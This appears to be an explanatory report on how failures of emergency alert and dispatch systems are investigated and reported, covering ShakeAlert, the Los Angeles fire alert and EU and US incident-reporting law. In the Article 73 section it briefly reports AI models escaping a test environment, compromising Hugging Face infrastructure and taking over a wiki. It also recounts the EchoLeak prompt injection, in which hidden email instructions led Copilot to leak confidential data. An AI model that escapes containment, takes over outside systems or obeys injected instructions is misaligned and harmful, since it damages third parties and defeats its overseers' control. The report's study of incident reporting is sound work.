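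The same day, ShakeAlert's chief scientist said the data seemed to have come from five sensors and scientists were looking for an algorithm error, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. By 12 December, two seismologists had given Graff further details. Christie Rowe of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory said a faulty power system at one station had contributed to the mistaken warning. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said the station had caused data transmission problems and ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data. The operators had temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations. Lux said the warning was the system's first mistaken one in six years of public alerts.

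USGS published preliminary findings on 13 January 2026, 40 days after the alert. In USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the five readings have these causes:

| Stations | Cause of the false reading |
|---|---|
| Three | Faulty communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centres |
| One | A malfunctioning seismometer |
| One | Local noise in an urban area |

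Urban noise often triggers a station, though USGS says it is rarely strong enough to matter. Requiring several stations to agree should protect against such false triggers, but only if the stations fail independently. If each station had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a false reading in any minute, five independent stations would all give one in the same minute about once in 1.9 billion years. If three of them always failed together because they shared a faulty link, all five would give false readings in the same minute about once in 1,900 years. The real probabilities are unknown, but the five readings evidently gave ShakeAlert less confirmation than five independent readings would have.

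The findings are more specific about the stations than about the software. USGS says ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient", but doesn't say which check failed or how the readings combined into a magnitude of 5.9. It also doesn't mention the power fault that Rowe described. A faulty power supply could have disrupted the communications, but the published accounts don't establish whether it did.

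In a letter to USGS, Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, had asked why several stations reported shaking and what safeguards existed. The January findings explain the station reports well but the safeguards only in part. As of early December 2026, USGS does not appear to have published a final analysis. The study of the 2024 earthquake off California covers ShakeAlert's algorithms and data transmission in detail, and USGS could presumably publish a similar analysis of the false alert.

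### Los Angeles County, January 2025

Los Angeles County sends evacuation warnings with software from a company called Genasys. In its reply to a congressional inquiry, Los Angeles County (2025) describes how people and software share the work:

1. Commanders at the fire decide which zones need a warning and pass the request to the county's emergency operations centre.
2. Staff there choose the zones in Genasys ALERT and prepare the message.
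3. The software sends the text and a polygon, the outline of the target area, to IPAWS, the federal government's channel for public alerts.
4. IPAWS passes the alert on for delivery to phones in that area.

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, staff sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire to nearly 10 million people across the county. Other fires had already destroyed thousands of buildings. Staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025).

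The wording made the mistake worse. The warning applied to "your area", according to the Los Angeles Times' *After faulty cell alerts during fire emergency, L.A. County overhauls its system* (2025). The Long Beach Post quotes Garcia as suggesting that it should have named Calabasas and Agoura Hills, which would have let most recipients know it was not for them. The county has since added the date and time to its message templates.

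Los Angeles County (2025) said the next day that the error arose after the alert left its operations centre. Genasys later agreed that the operator had configured the alert correctly and that every other channel had the right target area. Genasys had an obvious interest in blaming the operator, so its agreement is strong evidence that the staff made no mistake. The polygon was missing only from the message to IPAWS, and without it the alert went to the whole county.

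### Why the missing polygon did not settle the cause

The alert stored in IPAWS lacked the polygon but didn't show how it was lost. The user interface could have lost it before the software tried to send it. A network fault could have interrupted the transfer, and the software then sent the text without it. Or IPAWS could have received the polygon and failed to save it. The stored alert would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a log that recorded the polygon at each handover, including any error message from the network. Neither Genasys nor the county appears to have published such a log.

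The explanations changed as the inquiry went on. The head of the county's emergency management office first blamed a software glitch. Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* paraphrases Richard Danforth, the head of Genasys, as telling shareholders that the polygon had "somehow disappeared". Genasys had not been able to reproduce the error, and Danforth added, "Is it our software? I don't know." In April, the county told Congress that Genasys had traced the problem to version 2 of its user interface, though county staff knew of nothing unusual on the screen. In May, Garcia's office called the problem a software failure, but reported that Genasys believed a network disruption had stopped the polygon from uploading.

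Genasys denied that its software had failed and blamed "a breakdown in connectivity and system redundancy". Its failure to reproduce the error is weak evidence about whether the software was at fault. A brief network fault during the fires would not recur on a test computer, and neither would a programming error that depended on the same fault or on unusual timing. For a useful replay, testers would have to interrupt the connection at different points and check whether the polygon disappeared.

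The two sides may also have been talking about different parts of the failure. Even if the network lost the polygon, the software sent an alert with no target area and did not warn the operator that it would go countywide. Genasys added a check within 48 hours. According to CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles*, the software now detects a missing target area and tells the sender that the alert will reach the entire county. That check would have given staff a chance to stop the original alert.

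Genasys also argued that its software had cut the average time between an evacuation request and an alert from 40–60 minutes to six, probably saving hundreds of lives. It didn't explain how it estimated the number of lives. A large gain in speed would be a good reason for the county to keep the software, but it doesn't help explain what happened to the polygon.

*As Eaton blaze burned in January, officials were just as confused* (Kofsky, 2025) describes emails that ABC News obtained through a public records request. In them, a county official complained to Genasys on 7 January that alerts for several zones were reaching only one of them. A Genasys employee replied the next day that the company had found "an underlying issue requiring further investigation". That fault made alerts too narrow, while the one on 9 January made an alert far too wide, so they may be unrelated. But in both cases,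 alerts went to a different area from the one the operator had set. An investigator who started with the 9 January alert would miss the earlier fault.

Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?* reports that the county also waited only three weeks before deploying Genasys in early December, based on data attached to archived alerts. Three other Californian counties had spent about a year on testing and training. More testing might not have found the fault, particularly if it occurred only when the network was under strain.

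In the days after the mistaken alert, some phones kept receiving old warnings. The county initially attributed these "echoes" to damaged phone towers, and in its April letter it still blamed equipment restarting after power cuts. Garcia's office later rejected the downed-tower explanation and pointed to overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. The FCC, the US communications regulator, has proposed a universal identification number for alerts, which would help equipment to recognise and block duplicates and help investigators to tell an echo from a new mistake.

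### Comparing the three investigations

| | Turkey | Nevada | Kenneth Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Far too few strong warnings | Warning of an earthquake that never happened | Warning sent far beyond its target |
| What the records established | Estimated magnitude and number of alerts | The five stations and the source of each false reading | Correct target chosen, polygon missing from the IPAWS message |
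| What remains uncertain | How the changed algorithm will handle another very large earthquake | Why the safeguards failed | Where and why the polygon disappeared |
| Main investigator | Google | USGS | A congressman's office |
| Time to the main public findings | 29 months | 40 days | Four months |

ShakeAlert's public records are the best of the three. Its automatic summary gave outsiders a fixed record to start from, and USGS could trace each false reading to a station. Google evidently kept enough data to simulate the Turkish earthquake again, but the public had to rely on Google to run the simulation and report the result. In Los Angeles, the records at both ends of the transfer were good, but evidence about the step between them was poor.

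The difference in speed is partly due to the kind of failure. In California, millions of people received a mistaken alert and could see within minutes that something was wrong. Most people in south-east Turkey received no alert, and they couldn't see that Google's servers had estimated a magnitude below 5. An operator that relies on complaints will therefore learn of its false alarms much sooner than its missed warnings. This doesn't excuse Google's assurance in 2023, because the company had, or should have had, access to its own alert counts.

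None of the main investigators had both independence and full technical access. Google and USGS examined their own systems, and the university seismologists who spoke about Nevada work with ShakeAlert. Garcia's office was independent of Genasys and the county, but it relied on written answers from them and from two federal agencies. It could compare those answers, but its central technical explanation came from Genasys.

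Garcia's report recognised this limit and suggested that the McChrystal Group, a consulting firm already reviewing the county's response to the fires, might look further into Genasys's explanation and how a network disruption could have occurred. The consultants' 130-page report doesn't mention the mistaken alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One county official said that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. The county officially responded that Garcia's report had already dealt with the matter.

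## How incidents get reported and which ones are missed

The mistaken Kenneth Fire warning reached so many phones that nobody had to report it. A missed cardiac arrest may never be discovered unless someone files a report. That person has to notice something went wrong, suspect the software and decide a report is worth filing. An investigator then needs evidence, an authority has to act on that evidence, and other services have to hear what the authority found.

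### Where reports get lost

In the 03:12 call, the first step could easily fail. The call-taker's shift ends long before the man dies, and the doctors on the ward don't know how the call was coded. The ambulance crew know that the patient was in cardiac arrest and that they were sent at second priority, but crews in Copenhagen had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they found.

Someone who does notice an error may not suspect the software, because a silent failure, such as the arrest scored 0.02, looks like an ordinary human mistake. False alarms are easier to blame on the system because staff see them on the screen, so staff complaints will probably overrepresent false alarms relative to misses.

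The best figures on the decision to report come from hospitals. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, identified harm to Medicare patients from their medical records and found that the hospitals' reporting systems contained about 14% of these events. Hospital administrators said that staff had not seen 62% of all the events as reportable, and that another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. On the administrators' account, then, staff more often failed to recognise a reportable event than failed to report one they had recognised. The reported share could well be lower in a control room, because a call-taker hears a voice for a few minutes, while hospital staff can watch a patient for days.

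Reports about medical AI often lack the evidence to show whether the AI was involved. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices with AI functions. They judged 108 (25.2%) to be potentially related to the AI, but 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for reports among 823 AI devices on the US market and found 943. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them, and most of the others had none. Those without reports may be safe or rarely used, or their failures may have gone unreported.

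Even a well-documented report can lead to no change. The inspector general found that hospitals rarely changed a policy or practice because of a reported event. When an authority does draw a lesson from a report, the lesson still has to reach the other services that use the same product.

### What a count of reports can show

The number of reports, $R$, depends on the number of incidents, $N$, the share that someone notices, $d$, and the share of those that someone reports, $r$:

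$$R = N \times d \times r$$

Suppose two ambulance services each receive 20 incident reports in a year. The first had 200 incidents, and its staff noticed 20% of them and reported half of those. The second had 40 incidents, and its staff noticed all of them and reported half. If the first service trains its staff to notice 40% of incidents, its reports will double to 40 even though it is no more dangerous than before. A bonus for fewer reports would therefore give its manager a reason to cancel the training.

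Comparing the two services requires the number of calls each handled as well as $N$. If the first service handled a million calls and the second 50,000, the first had 0.2 incidents per 1,000 calls and the second 0.8. The first therefore had five times as many incidents but a quarter of the incident rate.

A service can estimate how many incidents go unreported if it has a second way of finding them. For example, staff might report 20 missed cardiac arrests, while a separate check of hospital records finds 30. Suppose staff had also reported six of those 30, or 20%. If that share holds for all missed arrests, there were about 20 / 0.2 = 100. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that cases found by one source are no more likely than others to be found by the second. That is doubtful here, because an arrest that is obvious to staff is probably also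 obvious in the hospital records, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

### What Article 73 requires

For high-risk systems, the AI Act turns one kind of report into a legal duty. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, in the country where it happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

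- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition leaves out near misses. If the model gives a cardiac arrest a score of 0.02 and the call-taker recognises it anyway, the provider does not have to report the error, even though another call-taker might have missed the arrest. The definition would also leave out most false public warnings, including the Kenneth Fire one, unless someone was seriously harmed.

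Industry has criticised several of the other terms as vague, according to DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission tried to clarify some of them in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025). The draft describes a malfunction as a function that doesn't perform as intended, or a system that falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. A dispatch model with a stated sensitivity of 85% can miss 15% of cardiac arrests and still meet that stated performance. But the draft also lists "misclassifications" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions, which would include all of those misses. Copenhagen's model missed about 166 arrests in 16 months, or about ten a month. The provider would have to examine each one for a link to serious harm if every misclassification counts, but if only falling short of the stated performance counts, the authority might never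 hear about the most common dangerous failure of such a system.

The harm can be indirect. In one European Commission example that resembles emergency dispatch, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In general, a malfunction counts as a cause if, without it, the harm would not have occurred or would more likely than not have been avoided.

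That test works badly for cardiac arrest, because most patients die even when the service does everything right. Suppose a timely alert raises survival from 10% to 15%. If the model misses 1,000 arrests, 900 patients die instead of 850. The misses caused 50 of the 900 deaths, so the chance that a miss caused any particular death is about 6%. A provider could truthfully say that each patient would probably have died anyway, and report none of the 50 deaths. The Article seems stricter, because after a death the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. The draft's test also applies to the harm "in its concrete form", which might cover a death that merely came sooner. A final text should make clear which reading applies.

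The draft also excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. In the 03:12 call, the banner appeared and the call-taker coded the call as a faint, so the provider would probably call it a user's error. It is debatable whether such an error is unexpected when most alerts are false, since Copenhagen's designers worried from the start that false alarms would damage the system's credibility. EU medical device law, which the draft quotes in a footnote, includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" in its definition of an incident. That definition would fit the call much better if another window covered the banner after nine seconds.

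For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Providers report a death involving such a device to the device regulator instead. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems who already have an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law.

### Deadlines and preserving the system

The provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit drops to ten days if someone has died. It drops to two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a widespread infringement, which is roughly an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A dispatch server that fails for an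 hour would probably not qualify for the two-day limit, because the disruption can be reversed. The European Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include destroyed equipment and patient data that cannot be restored.

All these periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If an ambulance service matches its calls to hospital records every three months, a provider that reports a death 100 days after it happened may still be on time. If the service never matches them, the reporting period may never start. Matching calls to outcomes is therefore as important as the deadline, but Article 73 doesn't require it.

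Article 26(5) also requires the deployer, the service that used the system, to inform the provider of a serious incident "immediately", which the draft explains as within 24 hours. The deployer must then tell the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations, which could be hard for a small control room that has neither the model nor anyone who understands it.

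A provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, but Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete version. For the most capable general-purpose models, which fall under a separate regime, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that.

The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But until it has informed the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives software updates, configuration changes, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files as examples. Genasys added its check for a missing target area within 48 hours of the mistaken alert. A provider under Article 73 could make an equally quick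 repair, but it should tell the authority first. It would also be wise to keep an untouched copy of the old version, because without one nobody could replay the failure, even if the authority had been notified.

The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and the national authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the findings or tell other ambulance services about them. The draft's entry on the Commission's own role is a single line that mentions an alert system.

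### When the duty applies

The 2026 amendment did not clearly postpone Article 73. Holistic AI's *Article 113* still lists 2 August 2026 as the general application date. For Annex III systems, which include emergency dispatch, only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III move to 2 December 2027. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date unchanged and the requirements for high-risk systems postponed.

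Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, tells firms that the reporting duty for Annex III systems starts on 2 December 2027. The practical argument for this date is strong, because the amendment also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is in Section 3, which was postponed too. So even if the provider's reporting duty starts earlier, as on a literal reading, an ambulance service would not yet have to tell the provider about a death. No court appears to have ruled on when the reporting duty starts.

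Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a type and model, so a service could buy a new copy in 2029 of a product first sold in 2026 and remain outside the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Copenhagen's alert system has been in use since 2020, so unless someone significantly redesigns it, its provider may owe no report under Article 73 until then. The rule also gives providers a reason to avoid redesigning old models, which may most need replacing.

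As of early December 2026, the Commission also does not appear to have adopted a final version of the guidance. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission instead opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September, with comments due by 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Later in November, the Commission listed the guidance as still under preparation in its proposal for the amendment, and Latvijas Banka still describes it as a draft.

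The only prominent filings so far concern general-purpose models. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write that OpenAI informed the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. They regard the incident as reportable but warn that future ones may not be. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to fit that episode into the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working. So at least one company has reported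 more than the law clearly required, though it did so under intense public attention that the supplier of a regional dispatch tool would rarely face.

The AI Office may also receive reports about some dispatch tools. Under the amendment, it supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, and it receives the serious incident reports for those systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that sells a triage assistant based on its own language model therefore reports to the AI Office, while a company that builds the same assistant on someone else's model reports to a national authority. Reports of two deaths with the same cause could go to different offices, and whether anyone connects them will depend on the Commission.

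### Reporting duties in the United States

In July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in September with Senate Bill 53. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit and takes effect in January 2027.

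Neither law was written with dispatch tools in mind. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A classifier fitted to the recordings of one emergency service would use a tiny fraction of that, so its supplier would have no duty to report. If the tool runs on a frontier model, the developer of that model is covered, but a missed cardiac arrest would still be hard to fit into the Californian definition. It lists:

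- stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a few specified kinds of conduct
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

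A model's low score in response to "snoring" involves neither loss of control nor deception. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also oversees the state's 911 system.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. Healthcare facilities, including ambulance providers, also have reporting duties. These rules cover a dispatch tool only if it is a medical device, which depends on what it does and what its maker says it is for. US law exempts administrative software and some tools that support a professional's decision. Even if the tool is a medical device, the facility rules probably don't cover a call centre run by a sheriff's office, because it probably isn't a healthcare facility. Telephone companies have to report major 911 outages to the FCC, but a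 software error in assessing a call that connected isn't an outage.

A patient can die after an AI error at a US dispatch centre without the centre having any AI-specific duty to report it to a regulator. The case might still become known through a lawsuit, a contract or a local rule, but other centres would learn about it only by chance.

### Confidential reports and news databases

Aviation has long collected the events that a law on serious incidents leaves out. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has taken reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff since 1976. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the people reading the reports can't fine or suspend those who write them. It works as follows:

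1. A pilot describes what happened and gives contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the pilot with questions.
3. They remove the identifying details and return the part of the form that has the pilot's name on it.
4. The anonymous version goes into a public database, and urgent hazards go to the organisations that can fix them.

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, because the FAA will generally not penalize them for breaking a rule inadvertently if they report it within ten days, subject to a few further conditions. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. ASRS warns against treating its numbers as rates, since reporting is voluntary and some people are much more willing to report than others.

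US wildland firefighters can report unsafe conditions through SAFENET, whether or not anyone was hurt. In September 2025, a safety officer at the Garnet Fire in California used it to report four false text messages sent to 911 over several days (SAFENET (2025)). One described a person on fire, and another described a vehicle rollover involving a named engine crew, who were asleep away from the fireline after a night shift. Each message led to an emergency response into an already dangerous area, and commanders had to check that all their people were safe. The officer wrote that some of it "seems to be artificial intelligence".

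That suspicion would be far too weak for a report under Article 73, and nobody had suffered serious harm. But other fire crews would want to know about such messages on the first day, well before detectives had traced them. The report is poor evidence about AI because it doesn't quote the messages in full or explain the suspicion, and someone with a radio scanner could also have learned the crews' names. The published entry includes no findings from an investigation, so a researcher who counted it as an AI incident would be relying on a guess.

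Databases built from news coverage can record an incident without anyone inside the organisation coming forward. The AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, both draw on news articles (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). The OECD's monitor, for example, has an entry on the Seattle fire department's 911 software. Anyone can search these databases for precedents, but their contents depend on what journalists hear about and choose to report. A death on a ward two days after a badly sorted call is less likely to make the news than a false alert on millions of phones.

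The AI Incident Database's entry for the false earthquake alert in Nevada also shows how little such a record may contain. It is based on two news reports from December 2025, which appeared before USGS published its findings about the five stations. A program classified the incident under "lack of capability or robustness" in a standard list of AI risks and gave "AI" as the main cause. But ShakeAlert uses conventional seismology, and three of the five false readings came from faulty communications, so anyone who uses such entries to count AI failures by cause will count this one wrongly.

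| | Article 73 | ASRS and SAFENET | News databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the report | The provider | The people doing the work | Journalists, through editors or software |
| What qualifies | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | Any safety concern, including near misses | An event that made the news |
| Who can read it | Authorities | Everyone, without names | Everyone |
| Likely gap | Misses that nobody links to harm | Problems that staff can't see | Quiet failures and technical causes |

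All three would miss an arrest that the model scored 0.02 and nobody followed up.

### What a report should contain

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for incidents that involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a database. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which looks for a chain of causes instead of one culprit, and sort the causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. (The term doesn't imply that the agent has a mind like a person's.)

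Suppose a dispatch agent looks up earlier calls from an address, reads the transcript and recommends a vehicle. It sends no ambulance because it mistakes the call for a repeat of one from the previous evening. The address database may have returned an old record without a date, which is a contextual factor. The agent may have had the date and ignored it, which is an error of observation. Or its developers may have instructed it to merge calls from the same address, which is a system factor. The description "AI failed to send ambulance" would fit all three, but each needs a different fix. Ezell and colleagues cite a similar example from Paeth and others, in which the same self-driving vehicle crashed twice, once after braking unexpectedly and once after misreading a stop sign. A crude classification would treat both crashes as the same kind of failure.

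To tell such causes apart, the framework separates what belongs in the report from what the developer or deployer should keep for investigators:

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, settings such as random seeds | Training and design documents, and a record of changes in each version |
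| Tools | Name, version, what each tool lets the agent do, and how to use it | What the agent asked each tool, what came back, and any errors |

The version number lets an authority see that deaths in two cities involved the same release, which neither city could know alone. The record of changes then shows whether the problem began with an update.

For a severe incident, the framework would also let investigators use the same version of the system with the same surrounding software. They could then carry out the kind of replay described earlier without relying on the provider's word. The provider would object that its code and model are trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access on the provider's premises or through a controlled connection.

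They also recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs them, or setting a longer period from the start where failures would be especially serious. Emergency dispatch is one such setting. Some AI companies agree to store none of an approved customer's data. Such an agreement would protect callers' privacy, but a dispatch service might then be unable to explain a death unless it kept its own logs.

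The framework is a proposal that still needs testing, as its main case study shows. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could list possible factors of all three kinds, but could not determine how the instructions got past the safeguards or why the model followed them. This supports their claim that public information is insufficient. It is still unknown whether investigators with the additional records would find the right cause and agree with one another about it.

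### Confidentiality and public disclosure

A call-taker who ignored a correct alert can best explain why, but also has the most to lose by doing so. The case for confidential reporting is that people who can't report privately often don't report at all. Companies have a similar reason to hold back, because a frank account of a defect can become evidence in a lawsuit. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings outside the company.

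Secrecy also causes problems, as Google's delay in publishing its Turkish alert counts shows. According to Hennis, the Commission has confirmed that it received OpenAI's report about the wiki, but not when the report arrived or under which article it was filed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it was made "without undue delay", as the law requires. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law and provides for an anonymised annual summary instead. Such a summary can show that the system is working in general, but a bereaved family can't use it to find out what happened on one call.

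A law can protect those who report incidents from punishment without keeping the facts secret. Hennis observes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed, reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That makes reporting easier without hiding anything. Under the same code, companies should also take account of near misses, a term the Act never uses. In aviation, by contrast, a pilot's account of a near miss stays anonymous, while accidents go to investigators who publish their findings. US law keeps the investigators' conclusion about the probable cause out of civil lawsuits.

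A similar division would suit emergency dispatch. After a death, the service and the provider would disclose the version, the scores, the alert threshold, the times and, if known, the cause. Call-takers could report near misses in confidence to a body that doesn't employ them. The hard cases are deaths in which the call-taker's private account is the only evidence of why they ignored a banner. Letting courts demand these accounts may discourage call-takers from writing them, but keeping them private may mean the family never learns why the banner was ignored. In aviation, ASRS does not protect reports of accidents, which favours the family.

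Anonymity is also harder to provide in a small service. SAFENET's entry on the Garnet Fire blanks out some names but leaves the fire, the dates and the job title, so colleagues could probably identify the officer. In a control room with six people on the night shift, everyone there would know who wrote a report about a collapsed man at 03:12. A national body could hold such reports until it had several similar ones and then publish them together, but other services would wait longer for the warning.

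## Whether written reasons show why a decision was made

Call-takers often know how a call ended when they file an incident report, and that knowledge can change the reasons they give. Emergency services try to record reasons earlier, in decision logs. Some AI systems also produce written reasons for their outputs, which can read much like a person's, but an investigator has to test them differently.

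### What a decision log contains

A decision log is a record of a responsible person's decisions, kept by them or for them. A full entry gives the time, the information the person had, the options open to them, their choice and their reason. An automatic event log can show that a commander sent for two more fire engines at 21:14, but only the commander can supply the reason. The information matters because a court should judge the commander on what they knew at 21:14, not on what people learned later.

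Police, fire and ambulance services in Britain share a procedure called the Joint Decision Model, which comes from JESIP, a programme that helps the three services work together. Commanders gather information, assess the risks and form a working strategy, consider their powers and policies, identify options, then act and review the result before starting the cycle again. JESIP's *Joint Decision Log*, last updated in March 2022, is their shared template for recording decisions.

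At larger incidents, a commander may have a loggist, a trained colleague who writes down the commander's decisions and reasons. This lets the commander concentrate on the incident, and it makes the record harder to alter secretly afterwards because someone else wrote it. But the loggist can only record what the commander says aloud.

In the US, supervisors at every level usually use the incident command system's Activity Log (ICS 214) to list times and "notable activities", such as assignments, completed tasks and injuries. The form has no column for options or reasons, so an investigator may be unable to tell from a properly completed log why a crew went to one street rather than another.

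Suppose that a woman calls an ambulance because her father collapsed at lunch. After 40 seconds, an alert for cardiac arrest appears, and the dispatcher decides not to follow it. The entry might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Decided at 14:27, written at 14:34, before the crew reported back |
| Information held | AI alert, score 0.78. Caller said her father "went down". Asked again about breathing. Caller said he was talking. Heard a man ask for water. |
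| Options | Top priority with a physician, or second priority with the caller kept on the line |
| Choice | Second priority, caller kept on the line |
| Reason | A man in cardiac arrest can't ask for water |
| Would change the decision | He stops answering, or his breathing changes |

An investigator can check most of this against the recording, which will show whether a man's voice asks for water and whether the dispatcher repeated the question. If the reason had been "clinical judgement", the investigator would have nothing to check. But even with the better entry, the recording can confirm only that the dispatcher could have heard the voice before deciding, not that they dismissed the alert because of it. The dispatcher may have dismissed the alert out of habit and noticed the voice a moment later.

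Writing such entries would take little time. Even if every alert in the Copenhagen trial had appeared on screen, each dispatcher would have seen fewer than six a month. Once a call was over, the dispatcher could write a line or two about any alert they had ignored, as long as they did so before learning what the crew had found.

### How fire commanders decide

The options section of the form is based on the assumption that people compare options before they choose. *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey, 2015) examined whether British fire commanders do this. National guidance at the time described three phases: assessing the situation, formulating a plan and carrying it out.

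Two of the researchers, both experienced fire officers, spent six consecutive 24-hour periods with each of six fire services. Twenty-three commanders wore head-mounted cameras at 33 incidents, including house fires, a coach crash with more than 60 casualties, and a storm-damaged roof. The researchers coded what each commander was doing as assessment, planning or action. Within 24 hours of the incident, each commander watched the footage and explained what they had been thinking, and the researchers used these explanations to check their coding.

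In 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander first assessed the situation and then went straight to action. On average, commanders assessed the situation about 41 times per incident and acted 17 times, but planned only five or six times. They rarely showed signs of anticipating how the incident would develop. After making a plan, they were about as likely to go back to assessing as to carry it out, although those with more experience in their role were more likely to carry it out.

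Commanders skipped planning just as readily at low-risk incidents where they had plenty of time, so time pressure doesn't fit the results. The psychologist Gary Klein's account of recognition-primed decisions may explain them better. In his account, an experienced person recognises a familiar kind of situation and does what usually works. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues did not assess whether the decisions were good, so skipping the planning phase may have done no harm. The cameras could also have missed some planning, since a commander may silently compare two ways into a building for three seconds without showing it. The researchers used the interviews to confirm their coding instead of as a separate measure.

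For many of these decisions, an honest entry under "options" would be "none considered". A commander who has to fill in the box anyway will be tempted to invent some. A Scandinavian study by Rake and Njå, described by Cohen-Hatton and colleagues, gives a hint of this. Commanders there also seemed to act by routine at real incidents, but when the researchers interviewed commanders about hypothetical ones, the answers contained more deliberation. A service that wants true entries should accept "I had seen this kind of fire before and acted at once" as a reason. The service can also check this reason against the commander's record, which will show how many such fires they have attended.

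### Reasons composed afterwards

If the call-taker in the 03:12 call first explains why they chose the faint code after the man's death, they have to remember a few seconds of an ordinary night shift while knowing that the code was wrong. If the man had only fainted, they might have described the same choice as sensible.

Earlier research with fire officers in simulated exercises, which Cohen-Hatton and colleagues cite, found that footage from helmet cameras made recollections more complete. But a recording also shows witnesses which facts their account has to fit. An investigator can get some of the benefit without the risk by taking one account before the witness hears the recording and another afterwards, and keeping both. If the call-taker doesn't mention the banner in the first account but explains in detail in the second why they rejected it, they probably composed the explanation after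 the event, even if it is sincere.

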